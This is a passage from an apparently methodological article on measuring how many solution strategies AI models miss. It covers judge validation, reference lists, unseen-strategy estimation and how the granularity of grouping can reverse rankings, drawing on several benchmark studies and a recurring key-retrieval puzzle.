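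These results seem to conflict with the hand check in *Rewarding the Rare*, where the trained model never had lower coverage than the untrained one. With α at 1, that paper's weight is close to the 1/n bonus. One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct solutions, while the hand check compared equal numbers of attempts, which favours the more accurate model. The experiments also used different models and judges, and group size scaled the whole learning signal in one but set an added bonus in the other. Both results could be right if training helped the larger model solve hard problems in new ways while reducing the variety among its correct solutions to easier ones.

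### How to check a judge

Evaluators can test a judge in four steps before relying on its counts.

1. Ask two people to label pairs of solutions independently, using the judge's criterion. Include solutions from every system in the comparison, especially any system trained for variety, and don't use these pairs to write the judge's instructions. Report kappa, and give the results for clear and disputed pairs separately. For a few problems, have people group the whole set and compare the number of groups.
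2. Shuffle the solutions and run the judge several times. This changes both their order and the batches they fall into, but it should not change the groups. The adjusted Rand index between runs measures how stable they are. If the number of strategies varies by one from run to run, a difference of one between two systems on that problem means nothing.
3. Add paraphrases to the set. The kinds of rewriting that Lee and colleagues used on distance measures can also test a judge, whose number of groups should not rise. Then try the reverse by changing the decisive step and keeping the wording. If the criterion separates tools, replacing "magnet" with "hook" in an otherwise identical answer should create a new group.
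4. Repeat the count with a second judge from another developer that played no part in training any of the systems. If the two judges rank the systems differently, have people label the solutions on which they disagree, and treat the ranking as undecided until then.

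## Building the list of known strategies and computing the missed-alternative rate

Evaluators who trust a grouping can apply it to solutions that people already know, and the resulting groups become the reference list. If L is the set of strategies on the list for one problem and F is the set of strategies in the system's solutions, the missed-alternative rate is

1 − |F ∩ L| / |L|

For a test with many problems, evaluators can pool the strategies, dividing the total number missed by the total number listed, or they can average the problems' separate rates. Suppose a system finds one of the six strategies for the key puzzle and the only known strategy for another problem. The pooled rate is 5/7, or 71%, while the average of the two problems' rates, 83% and 0%, is 42%. Pooling gives more weight to problems with long lists.

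### Five choices inside the formula

The formula does not specify who supplies the list, whether wrong solutions count, how many attempts the system gets, whether the request asks for several strategies, or what happens to strategies that are not on the list.

Suppose a system is asked once for several ways to retrieve the key and gives four answers. The first is to use a magnet on a string, and the second is to unscrew the grate with a coin. The third is to use a hook on a string, but the plan lowers the string before attaching the hook, so it fails. The fourth is to reach between the bars with long-handled tongs, which works but isn't on the list. The table changes one choice at a time.

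| Choice | Missed strategies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: six strategies listed, correct answers only, tongs ignored | hook, tape, screwdriver, vacuum cleaner | 4/6 = 67% |
| The person who wrote the list never thought of the tape or the vacuum cleaner | hook, screwdriver | 2/4 = 50% |
| Wrong answers count too | tape, screwdriver, vacuum cleaner | 3/6 = 50% |
| The system gets a second attempt and adds the screwdriver | hook, tape, vacuum cleaner | 3/6 = 50% |
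| The request asks for one way, and the system gives the magnet | all except the magnet | 5/6 = 83% |
| The tongs join the list | hook, tape, screwdriver, vacuum cleaner | 4/7 = 57% |

### A list of 217 strategies

Yang and colleagues built their list for 80 problems from three American school competitions, the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. The problems cover algebra, combinatorics, geometry, number theory and probability. The researchers left out geometry problems that depend on a diagram, because a model that missed a method might have failed to read the diagram. They included some problems with few known solutions to see whether models could find alternatives that people hadn't posted. The list has 217 strategies, an average of 2.71 per problem, and 13 problems have only one.

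Two pairs of coders tested the grouping on 30 problems, one pair taking 14 and the other 16. Coders often gave the same strategy different names, so the researchers matched the names using temporary slots, then checked whether both coders had marked each slot as present. The coders agreed on 93.3% of 180 slots, with a kappa of 0.865. One pair agreed much more closely than the other (kappa of 0.934 against 0.786).

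These figures somewhat overstate how well the coders agreed. Each problem had exactly six slots, and the published kappa implies that roughly half of them were empty. It is easy to agree that a slot is empty. The coders disagreed about roughly one in eight of the strategies that at least one of them had marked. The check also came after someone had decided which names meant the same thing, which is a large part of the judgement. The coders discussed their disagreements and then applied the agreed scheme to the other 50 problems, for which there is no agreement figure.

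### Matching the models' solutions to the list

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. All four developers have since released newer models. For each problem, the researchers asked each model once for a single solution and once for several strategies. The second request didn't specify how many strategies to give, which left the number up to the model.

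Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then coded 924 solutions. They assigned each one to a listed strategy or marked it as new, and judged whether the reasoning was valid and the result correct. They disagreed on at least one of these labels for 184 solutions, and human coders settled those cases.

One dispute was over a problem about the largest set of numbers from 1 to 25 in which no two numbers add up to another number in the set. (A number may be added to itself.) Gemini 3.1 Pro divided the numbers into chains whose neighbours differ by the smallest member of the set, so the set can't contain two neighbours from any chain. GPT-5.4 labelled this a new strategy, while Gemini 3.1 Flash matched it to a listed argument that counts shifted copies of the set. The human coders decided that it was new because, although similar to the listed argument, it showed more mathematical creativity,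 which is not part of the written criterion. They also said that it turns the problem into one about neighbours in a chain, a reason that fits the criterion better. Either label was defensible, and the choice determined whether the solution could count towards coverage.

Labels can also be wrong when both language models agree. Human coders rechecked 261 of these labels and chose a different strategy for about 40. If they disagreed with the rest at the same rate, the total would be about 100. GPT-5.4 also labeled its own solutions, which could have biased its labels, although the human decisions on disputed cases offer some protection.

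### What the four models missed

The table turns the published coverage into missed-alternative rates. Only valid solutions count, and strategies outside the list are ignored.

| Model | Problems solved when asked for several strategies | Listed strategies found | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 150 | 67 | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 | 130 | 87 | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77 | 128 | 89 | 41.0% |
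| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 100 | 117 | 53.9% |
| All four together | 80 | 175 | 42 | 19.4% |

A system that gave exactly one listed strategy for each problem would find 80 of the 217 strategies and miss 63.1%. Claude found only 20 more. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek differ by only two strategies, far too few to rank them given the uncertainty in the labels.

Claude's errors explain part of its high missed-alternative rate. It solved 76 problems when asked for one solution but only 69 when asked for several. On one geometry problem, it began with a listed method, dividing a hexagon into simpler shapes, but its areas contradicted one another and the coders marked the solution invalid. The problems Claude failed to solve account for about 30 of its 117 missed strategies. On the problems it solved, it missed about 46 or 47% of the strategies, still well above Gemini's rate.

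The missed-alternative rate also varies by subject. Together, the models missed only one of 37 listed strategies in algebra, but 15 of 53 in geometry. Claude on its own missed 69.8% of the geometry strategies. Each subject has only 14 to 19 problems, so these differences may not hold for mathematics in general.

### Strategies outside the list

The models also produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the list. Two of them were for the problem of the walker who may reach 4 within eight coin tosses. The list has four strategies for this problem, mostly ways of dividing the successful paths into cases. DeepSeek instead used dynamic programming, counting the successful paths for each position and number of remaining steps.

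Gemini used the reflection principle. Take any path that reaches 4 but ends below it, and swap left and right in every step after its first arrival at 4. The path now ends above 4, and each path ending above 4 comes from exactly one such swap. The number of successful paths is therefore twice the number that end above 4, plus the number that end exactly there:

2 · (1 + 8) + 28 = 46

There are 256 possible paths, so the probability is 46/256.

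In combinatorics, Gemini produced 41 distinct strategies, almost as many as the 43 on the list. But 16 of its strategies were not on the list, so it missed 18 of the listed ones. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have concluded that it missed two.

Adding the 50 new strategies to the list raises the total to 267 and gives these rates:

| Source of solutions | Original list | Enlarged list |
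|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| All four models together | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| The human solvers | 0% | 18.7% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek swap ranks, but by a margin of only one strategy. The human solvers have a missed-alternative rate of 0% on the original list only because it consists of their solutions. On the enlarged list, they missed slightly more strategies than the four models did together.

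Enlarging the list also favors the models already tested. It now contains every valid strategy that these four models produced, but nothing from models that weren't tested. A fifth model with equally good strategies of its own would get no credit for them unless the evaluators enlarged the list again and recalculated every earlier rate. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting solutions from sources outside the test and fixing the list before testing begins. They can then report new strategies separately.

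### More attempts

Yang and colleagues asked for several strategies two more times on 20 problems, four from each subject. The list for these problems has 55 strategies. Here, a strategy counts as missed only if it has not appeared in any run so far.

| Model | Missed after one run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 18 | 16 (29.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27 | 19 | 17 (30.9%) |
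| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 21 | 20 (36.4%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 28 | 25 (45.5%) |

Gemini was seven strategies ahead of DeepSeek after one run but only one ahead after three, so two systems can look very different or nearly the same depending on the number of attempts.

A strategy that appears in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of being absent from a single run, but only a 34% chance of being absent from three independent runs. DeepSeek probably had many such strategies. Gains were smaller in the third run for every model except Claude and Gemini, and those two gained only three and two strategies, respectively. With 20 problems, most of these later gains could be due to chance.

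Extra attempts also make the combined rate of 19.4% hard to interpret. The four models had four attempts between them, and Gemini alone would probably have gained part of their advantage by answering four times.

### Grouping human and model solutions together

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) groups human and model solutions with the same automatic method. Its benchmark, ProofRank, contains 382 difficult competition problems and measures several qualities of a proof, including how concise it is. The benchmark's diversity test uses 119 problems for which the human solutions form at least three groups.

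The procedure has four steps:

1. Each model solves the problem four times, in separate requests that don't ask for variety.
2. The language model GPT-OSS-120B checks the answers and removes solutions with gaps in their reasoning.
3. The same model summarises the main technique of each remaining solution.
4. It receives the summaries from all the models together and groups them by technique, ignoring differences in style, notation and minor calculations.

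The researchers then calculate the entropy of each model's solutions over the groups, and rank models by comparing them on problems that both solved.

To validate the grouping, Petrov and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B random subsets of the solutions and checked whether it put the same pairs together as before. When it grouped summaries, the average Rand index was 87.8% for human solutions and 88.6% for human and model solutions together. Grouping was less consistent with full texts (82.3% and 79.4%) and with lists of keywords (79.1% and 80.0%). The ordinary Rand index used here is not adjusted for chance, and a judge that made the same mistake every time would still score well. One that put everything in a single group would score 100%. They inspected the groups by hand to rule out such errors, but they report no comparison with groups made by people.

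On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions fell outside every group of human solutions. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the mathematics was new, because their collection of human solutions is incomplete. 31% of the human solutions matched no model's solution.

That 31% resembles a missed-alternative rate, but it is a share of solutions rather than strategies. Suppose ten people retrieve the key, seven with a magnet and one each with a hook, a coin and a vacuum cleaner. A system that uses only the magnet leaves 30% of the human solutions unmatched but misses three of the four strategies, or 75%. Popular strategies are easier to match, so the share of strategies that the models missed was probably higher than 31%.

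The off-list solutions also came from different subjects in the two studies. Petrov and colleagues found many in geometry and number theory, where models used complex numbers, coordinates or obscure theorems. In geometry, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions fell outside the human groups. Yang and colleagues found 11 off-list strategies in those two subjects and 36 in combinatorics and probability. This could be because the problems differed or because the lists did. For the hexagon problem, Yang's group put similar triangles, trigonometry and other ways of calculating lengths into one broad strategy, so fewer solutions could count as off-list.

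### Asking for several methods changes the ranking

Petrov and colleagues also asked 11 of the models for several distinct methods in one request. On average, the number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, while the number of correct solutions out of four fell from 2.20 to 1.73. The method count appears to include wrong solutions, since some models have more methods than correct answers. The rankings in the next table use only correct solutions. The last column comes from a separate test where the researchers named a technique from a human solution and told the model to use it.

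| Model | Diversity rank by default | Rank when asked for several methods | Distinct methods | Correct solutions of four | Success with a named technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 1 | 1.42 → 3.05 | 3.80 → 3.46 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 2 | 1.58 → 2.31 | 3.51 → 3.34 | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1.70 → 2.46 | 2.74 → 1.72 | 52.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 10 | 2.26 → 2.32 | 1.30 → 0.91 | 27.2% |

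GPT-5.6 Sol went from ninth place to first, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from first to tenth. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The rankings can differ this much because the two kinds of request test different things. In four separate requests, a model can't see its earlier answers, so their variety depends on chance, whereas in a single request it can avoid a method it has just used.

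Correctness also matters more in the single request. Its ranking closely followed the ranking for named techniques, with a correlation of 0.90. A missed-alternative rate from separate requests is therefore weak evidence of what a user would get by asking for alternatives.

### Strategies that nobody has listed

An incomplete list biases the rate upward or downward. Suppose the list for the key puzzle contains only the magnet, the hook and the screwdriver. One system finds the magnet and the hook, and another finds the magnet, the tape and the vacuum cleaner. On the short list, the first system misses 33% and the second 67%. On the full list of six, the first misses 67% and the second 50%, which reverses their order.

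The rate is probably too low more often than too high. People tend to list common strategies first, and models tend to use them too. Contest solutions are also available online, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them in training. That would help a model find the listed strategies but not the unlisted ones.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because some species never appear in their samples. Anne Chao proposed a simple estimate in 1984. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen species is

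f₁² / (2·f₂)

Suppose 12 people each retrieve the key independently. Six use the magnet, two the hook, two the screwdriver, one the tape and one the coin. Two strategies appear once and two appear twice, so the estimate is 2²/(2·2) = 1 unseen strategy. That happens to be right here, since the vacuum cleaner is the only strategy nobody used.

Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator*, explain why the formula works. Suppose there are S strategies, all equally common, and each appears λ times on average. The expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice are

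S·e^(−λ), S·λ·e^(−λ) and S·(λ²/2)·e^(−λ)

Putting the last two into Chao's formula gives S·e^(−λ), which is exactly the number not seen. If some strategies are rarer than others, the formula gives at most the expected number unseen, so the estimate is cautious, at least when the sample is large enough for the counts to be close to their expected values.

In a small sample, one different choice can change the estimate a lot. If one of the two hook users had chosen the magnet instead, three strategies would have appeared once and only one twice, and the estimate would have risen from 1 to 4.5. If no strategy appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a version that adds 1 to f₂, which gives 0.67 for the original sample and 2.25 for the changed one.

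No formula can detect strategies so rare that they almost never appear. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that there could be any number of these, so they set a minimum probability before analysing the error.

The formula also assumes independent samples, and solutions on a contest website aren't independent. Someone who has read three posted solutions usually adds a fourth because it is different. Repeats are then rarer than among people working alone, which makes f₁ too large, f₂ too small and the estimate too high. Independent solutions from a class of students or repeated attempts by a model in separate requests would suit the formula better.

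For a model, the estimate covers only strategies that it would eventually produce under the same request, not everything missing from the human list. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method, a smoothed Good–Turing estimator, to estimate a model's unseen knowledge from how often items appear in its output. In its experiments, models typically expressed only 20–50% of the knowledge they were estimated to have, and including the unseen part changed the ranking of models by the number of theorems they knew. Evaluators can use such an estimate to detect that they stopped sampling too early, but not to identify the missing strategies.

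### "Did not produce" and "could not produce"

Even several runs without a strategy are only weak evidence that the system could not produce it. If a strategy is absent from n independent runs, the highest chance per run that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three runs this is 63%, and for 100 runs it is 3%. So the 16 strategies that Gemini missed in all three runs may include some it would have found in a fourth.

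Asking the model to use a named strategy is a more direct test. Petrov and colleagues tried this with 445 techniques from human solutions, leaving out those that GPT-OSS-120B had used in its own first attempt. An attempt succeeded only if the solution was correct and used the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.8% of cases, although by default its four solutions to a problem used an average of only 1.42 methods. It can therefore probably use most of the alternatives it leaves out by default. Hou and Tang found the same with rarely chosen answers to logic puzzles.

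Success with a named technique doesn't show that the model would have thought of it alone, since choosing the technique may be the hardest part of the problem. Failures are also hard to interpret, because some may have come from the difficulty of the problem rather than the technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded with the named technique in only 27.2% of cases, but it also gave complete, correct solutions to fewer than half of ProofRank's problems when free to choose its method. In addition, the judge that decided whether a solution used the technique was wrong in about 9% of the cases the researchers checked.

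To find out why a system missed the vacuum cleaner, an evaluator can ask it for several ways to get the key, repeat that request, and then ask how to get the key with a vacuum cleaner. If the system succeeds only on the last request, it can use the strategy but did not suggest it. If it repeatedly fails on that request too, but solves the puzzle in other ways, there is some evidence that it can't use the strategy, at least with that wording and number of attempts.

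## Measuring how granularity changes the missed-alternative rate

Merging two strategies can change both parts of the missed-alternative rate, the number of alternatives missed and the length of the reference list. A coarser grouping can therefore raise or lower the rate even when the system's answers stay the same.

### What a merge does to the count

Suppose a system misses m of the n strategies on a list, so its missed-alternative rate is m/n. Merging two strategies shortens the list by one, and the merged strategy counts as found if the system produced either of the two.

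| Strategies merged | Found afterwards | Missed afterwards | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two found | k − 1 | m | m/(n − 1) |
| One found, one missed | k | m − 1 | (m − 1)/(n − 1) |
| Two missed | k | m − 1 | (m − 1)/(n − 1) |

Merging two strategies into one either leaves the number missed unchanged or lowers it by one. Any coarser grouping comes from a series of such merges, so it can't contain more missed strategies than the finer grouping it came from. A system that misses nothing on the fine list therefore misses nothing on the coarse one. The converse is false, because if all the strategies are merged into one, any system that solved the problem misses nothing.

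Merging strategies can raise or lower the missed-alternative rate. Suppose a system found k of n strategies and missed the other m, so its rate is m/n. Merging two found strategies raises the rate by m/(n(n − 1)), because the number of misses stays the same while the total shrinks. Merging a missed strategy with any other, found or missed, lowers the rate by k/(n(n − 1)). If the system found at least one strategy, repeated merging can lower the rate to 0, when every missed strategy is merged with a found one, or raise it as high as m/(m + 1), when all the found strategies are merged into one and the missed ones stay separate.

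The proof requires each group in the coarser grouping to be made up of whole groups from the finer one. Raising the threshold on a single distance meets this condition under the usual joining rules, but switching to another distance may not. The causal-link distance gave five groups at a threshold of 0.7, and the action-set distance gave four at 0.6. A system that finds the magnet, the hook and the tape misses two of the five groups but three of the four. It misses more of the four because the action-set distance separates the screwdriver from the coin, which the causal-link distance had joined. One language-model judge can likewise separate solutions that another joins, even if it forms fewer groups overall.

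### Two systems that change places

In the key puzzle, suppose System 1 finds the magnet, the hook and the tape, and System 2 finds the screwdriver and the vacuum cleaner. Their missed-alternative rates then depend on whether the three string tools count as one strategy and whether the two grate tools do. Each cell gives the rate for System 1, then for System 2.

| | Screwdriver and coin separate | Screwdriver and coin merged |
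|---|---|---|
| Magnet, hook and tape separate | 6 strategies: 50%, 67% | 5 strategies: 40%, 60% |
| Magnet, hook and tape merged | 4 strategies: 75%, 50% | 3 strategies: 67%, 33% |

When plans are compared by their actions, raising the threshold reduces the number of groups from six to four and then to three. The first step merges three strategies that System 1 found and System 2 missed. System 1 still has three misses, now out of four groups, while System 2's misses fall from four to two. The second step merges the coin and screwdriver groups, which removes one miss for each system, because System 1 had missed both and System 2 had missed only the coin. System 1's missed-alternative rate starts 17 percentage points below System 2's and ends 33 points above it.

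At a threshold of 0.7, the causal-link distance produces the five groups in the upper right cell, and System 1 does better, with a missed-alternative rate of 40% against 60% for System 2. With the action-set distance at the same threshold, the rates are 67% and 33%, so two evaluators who used the same plans and threshold but different distances could publish opposite rankings.

The grate tools affect the size of the gap but not which system is ahead. System 1 is ahead in both cells of the top row and behind in both cells of the bottom row. Under all three distances, the ranking changes where the string plans merge, which happens at a threshold of 0.57 for actions, 0.75 for causal links and 0.38 for states.

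Which ranking is right depends on the reader. The shopkeeper who has run out of magnets learns more from System 1, which offers two substitutes. The engineer learns more from System 2, because all three of System 1's solutions fail if the string is too short.

If one system finds every strategy that another finds, merging strategies cannot make it rank lower, because it still reaches every group that the other reaches. But if each system finds at least two strategies, including one that the other missed, an evaluator can favour either system by choosing how to divide the strategies into two groups. If the vacuum cleaner is in one group and everything else is in the other, System 2 misses nothing and System 1 misses half the groups. If the magnet is alone instead, the result is reversed. Few purposes would justify either division, so having to state a criterion limits how far an evaluator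 can skew the comparison.

Testing more problems doesn't necessarily remove the effect. If one system usually offers variants of a single method and another offers one version each of several methods, the same reversal can occur on many problems and remain in the average.

### One set of program pairs at three levels

DivAlgo, the benchmark that Jangra and Muresan built from programming contests, applies several levels of granularity to solutions written by people. They started with 11,690 problems from Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder, and kept those with a problem statement and at least 20 correct C++ programs. Removing duplicates left 9,193 problems with an average of 176 correct programs each.

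For every problem, they looked for two programs that used different algorithms. Asking language models to compare all the programs would have cost too much, so they narrowed the choice in steps:

1. A comparison of the dependencies between instructions picked 10 programs that were far apart, and an embedding model picked six. The researchers added five at random. After overlaps, a typical problem had 19 candidates.
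2. The same two measures ranked the possible pairs by similarity. The three least similar pairs with no program in common went on to the next step.
3. Two small language models judged whether the programs in a pair used different algorithms, and a third broke ties.

The finished benchmark has one pair for each of 7,623 problems, and 1,000 of those problems form the test set. The first step favours outliers, so the pairs indicate how much human solutions can differ, not which are most common.

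Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labelled each program at three levels. The *paradigm* is the general kind of algorithm, such as dynamic programming or a greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at every step. The *technique* is more specific, such as keeping running totals. The *data structure* is how the program stores its data, such as in an array or a two-dimensional table. There are 13 paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures, and a program can have several labels at each level.

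Jangra and Muresan count 3,276 pairs that differ in paradigm, 2,000 that share a paradigm but differ in technique, and 1,672 that differ only in data structure. The next table gives running totals of these counts, from the coarsest distinction to the finest. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical system that finds exactly one program from every pair.

| Two programs are different strategies if they differ in | Pairs that count as different | Share of all pairs | Missed by a system that finds one of each pair |
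|---|---|---|---|
| paradigm | 3,276 | 43% | 30% |
| paradigm or technique | 5,276 | 69% | 41% |
| paradigm, technique or data structure | 6,948 | 91% | 48% |

The imaginary system misses one strategy on a problem if the pair counts as two, and none if it counts as one. At the coarsest level, the list has 7,623 + 3,276 = 10,899 strategies, of which the system misses 3,276, or 30%. The pairs are the same in every row, so the rise from 30% to 48% comes entirely from the granularity. Every merge here joins a missed strategy to a found one, so the rate only falls as the grouping gets coarser.

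The percentages apply to pairs chosen for being different, so ordinary pairs would probably share more labels. The other 675 pairs have the same labels at all three levels, even though they passed every selection step. Either the 99 labels leave out some real differences between algorithms, or the language models separated some programs that use the same algorithm.

### Judges who agree on the order but not on the line

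Before choosing the pairs, Jangra and Muresan tested six language models as judges on 100 random pairs. Each judge rated a pair as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. A recursive and an iterative version of the same dynamic program, for example, should count as a variation. A pair is very distinct only if the algorithms are fundamentally different and have either different theoretical foundations or running times that grow at different rates.

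Jangra and Muresan compared each judge with the majority verdict of the other five. Given one pair that the majority considered different and one that it considered the same, a judge ranked the first as more different about 85% of the time. Yet the rank correlations between judges' ratings were only about 0.46 to 0.74. Jangra and Muresan conclude that the judges order the pairs similarly but use different thresholds for calling a pair "different".

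In the key puzzle, one judge might rate the magnet and the hook "a variation" and the magnet and the vacuum cleaner "distinct". Another might rate the same pairs "distinct" and "very distinct". Both judges put the pairs in the same order, but if solutions rated "distinct" or higher count as different strategies, only the second judge separates the magnet from the hook.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't fully establish it. Rank correlation measures agreement on order, so values as low as 0.46 suggest some disagreement about order too. A four-step scale produces many ties, though, which can lower the correlation. Comparing the share of pairs that each judge called different would be a more direct test.

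Three language models rated 14,195 pairs on the same four-level scale, and Jangra and Muresan then used the rated pairs to train their own similarity measure. The majority ratings were 4,465 identical, 2,880 variations, 4,318 distinct and 2,532 very distinct. The share of pairs counted as different is 18% if only "very distinct" pairs are included, 48% if "distinct" pairs are added, and 69% if variations are added too. Moving the cutoff by one rating therefore changes the share by more than most of the differences between systems described so far.

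### Coverage at each level

Jangra and Muresan then tested whether models could reproduce both human programs in a pair. They used 484 test problems in which the two programs shared no label at the level that separated them. A model's program matches a human program if they share a label. A problem counts as covered only if ten sampled programs include a match for each human program.

The best model overall was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The researchers tried four ways of prompting it:

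- separate requests for one program
- requests for five programs at once
- iterative requests, in which the model saw its earlier programs and had to find a fundamentally different approach
- requests that gave the model the labels of each human solution.

They also measured the coverage of other human solutions to the same problems. The figures below are percentages of problems covered.

| How the two human solutions differ | Problems | Separate requests | Five at once | Iterative | Labels given | Other human solutions |
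|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 245 | 28.2 | 50.2 | 60.8 | 46.6 | 70.0 |
| Technique | 87 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 37.9 | 40.9 | 59.0 |
| Data structure | 90 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 79.6 |

With iterative requests, the model's coverage fell from 60.8% to 37.9% and then to 23.3% as the difference became finer. Each row uses different problems, so the drop can't all be attributed to granularity. Pairs that differ in paradigm appear only in the first row and were not regrouped at the other two levels.

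The human figures show that the problems differ in other ways. Merging strategies on one set of problems can't lower the share of fully covered problems, because a solver who missed nothing still misses nothing. From the bottom row of the table to the top, the model's figures rise each time, as they would for one set of problems, but the human figures fall from 79.6% to 59.0% before rising to 70.0%. The 95% intervals for the first two human figures are 72–87% and 50–68%, so the fall is probably due to something about the problems or the labels rather than chance.

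Covering both solutions is also a stricter test than the missed-alternative rate, because a model that fails it may have missed one human solution or both. With iterative requests, the model's missed-alternative rate on the two listed solutions is therefore between 20% and 39% for paradigms, 31% and 62% for techniques, and 38% and 77% for data structures. For the other human solutions, the ranges are 15–30%, 21–41% and 10–20%, respectively. The model clearly missed more for data structures, where the two ranges don't overlap. They overlap for paradigms and techniques, so which rate is higher is uncertain at those levels.

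Jangra and Muresan infer that it is harder to get a model to vary its data structures than its paradigms. Programming habits could explain part of the gap, since ten people have different habits while one model tends to write in a consistent style. An array and a C++ vector have different labels but can often do the same job, so some differences at the finest level may be closer to surface differences than to differences in strategy.

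The iterative request may also have lowered coverage by asking for a "fundamentally different" algorithm, which discourages a model from keeping the algorithm and changing only how it stores the data. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because giving the model the labels produced even lower coverage, 15.5%.

In another test, the researchers identified which of the two human paradigms a model normally used, then asked it for the other one. The measured overlap with the requested paradigm rose from 15.4% to 34.7%, compared with 93.8% for the model's usual paradigm. The models could therefore produce some of the strategies they left out by default, but not reliably.

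DivAlgo also includes the Vendi score, which measures variety without requiring a rule for when two solutions count as the same strategy. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the most varied of 24 models scored 4.84 when each program came from a separate request. With iterative requests and 25 programs each, Gemma 4 31B reached 70.5% of the human score. If the score counted algorithms, 14.27 for an average of 26.6 human programs would mean about one new algorithm for every two programs. That seems high for contest problems, so the similarity measure probably also responds to differences in coding.

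### A curve over thresholds

An evaluator who measures the distance between solutions can plot the missed-alternative rate at every threshold. When solutions to the key puzzle are compared by their actions, the two curves cross at a threshold of 0.57. Readers can see from the plot that the ranking depends on how the string tools are treated, and can look up the threshold that suits their purpose.

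*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents that operate phone apps. It groups the agents' decisions with DBSCAN, which joins points lying within a chosen radius, and repeats the analysis with several radii and two distance measures. Reasoning still mostly increased the diversity of the agents' decisions, though many of the gains came with less stable behaviour. A conclusion that holds across these settings deserves more confidence than one tested at a single radius.

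Averaging the curve into one number hides the choice of threshold without removing it. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, System 1 misses 58% of alternatives and System 2 misses 54% when the plans are compared by actions. When they are compared by causal links, the averages are 53% and 58%, which reverses the order again. An average gives the most weight to the grouping that lasts over the widest range of thresholds, and that grouping may not be useful.

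### Several named levels

Named levels such as paradigm, technique and data structure are easier to understand than a numerical threshold such as 0.57. In the key puzzle, System 1 misses 50% of the tools, 67% of the general methods, and 50% of the options when solutions are grouped only by whether the grate stays in place. System 2 misses 67%, 33% and 0%, respectively.

Measuring the missed-alternative rate at three levels of granularity need not require three rounds of coding. If people sort the solutions at the finest level and record which groups merge at each coarser one, a program can calculate all the rates. Nesting the levels also helps catch mistakes in the labels or merges, because the number of missed alternatives can't rise from a finer level to a coarser one unless there is such a mistake.

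Having several rates also makes selective reporting easier. A developer could advertise System 1 using the rate for tools and System 2 using the rate for methods, and both claims would be true. Publishing the rates for all levels together guards against this.

### Graded credit

A scheme from research on mathematics teaching combines two levels in one score. Roza Leikin introduced it in *Exploring Mathematical Creativity Using Multiple Solution Tasks*. *Mathematical creativity in generally gifted and mathematically excelling adolescents* (Leikin and Lev, 2012) applied it to high school students in Israel who had to solve each problem in as many ways as they could.

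A student's first correct solution earns 10 points for flexibility. Each later solution earns

- 10 points if it belongs to a new group
- 1 point if it belongs to an earlier group but has a clear, minor difference
- 0.1 points if it is almost identical to an earlier solution.

Two solutions belong to different groups if their strategies use different representations, properties (such as theorems or auxiliary constructions) or branches of mathematics. With the decimal weights, a score of 21.3 means two groups, one variant and three near repeats.

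In one problem scored this way, 80 litres of jam are divided equally among jars. The cook empties four jars into the others, which raises the amount in each remaining jar by a quarter, and the student must find the original number of jars (20). Leikin and Lev report that five of six gifted students found two solutions from different groups, and the sixth found one. But the group's mean score was 15.03 and its median 15.05. Given those numbers of solutions, the scores can only have been 20, 20, 20, 10.1, 10.1 and 10. Two of the five students therefore earned only 0.1 for their second solution, so the scores and the description treat the same answers at different levels of granularity.

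The paper's examples contain a similar discrepancy. A solution using an equation in one variable earns only 1 point when it follows a solution using a system of two equations, although the results table puts the two in separate groups. Graded credit doesn't determine the boundaries between groups.

In the key puzzle, with general methods as the groups and tools as the variants, System 1 earns 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 points and System 2 earns 10 + 10 = 20. The full list is worth 33 points, so System 1 misses 64% of the available credit and System 2 misses 39%. The scores also distinguish System 1's one method with two variants from System 2's two methods with none.

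The ranking now depends on how much a variant scores. If a new group scores 1 and a variant scores w, System 1 scores 1 + 2w, System 2 scores 2, and the full list scores 3 + 3w.

| Value of a variant (w) | Credit missed by System 1 | Credit missed by System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 (Leikin's weight) | 64% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

A weight of 0 gives the missed-alternative rate for three strategies, and a weight of 1 gives the rate for six. Raising the weight moves the score gradually from the coarse grouping to the fine one, and the systems swap ranks at 0.5. A weight of 0.1 would be too low for the shopkeeper, who values a substitute tool almost as much as a new method.

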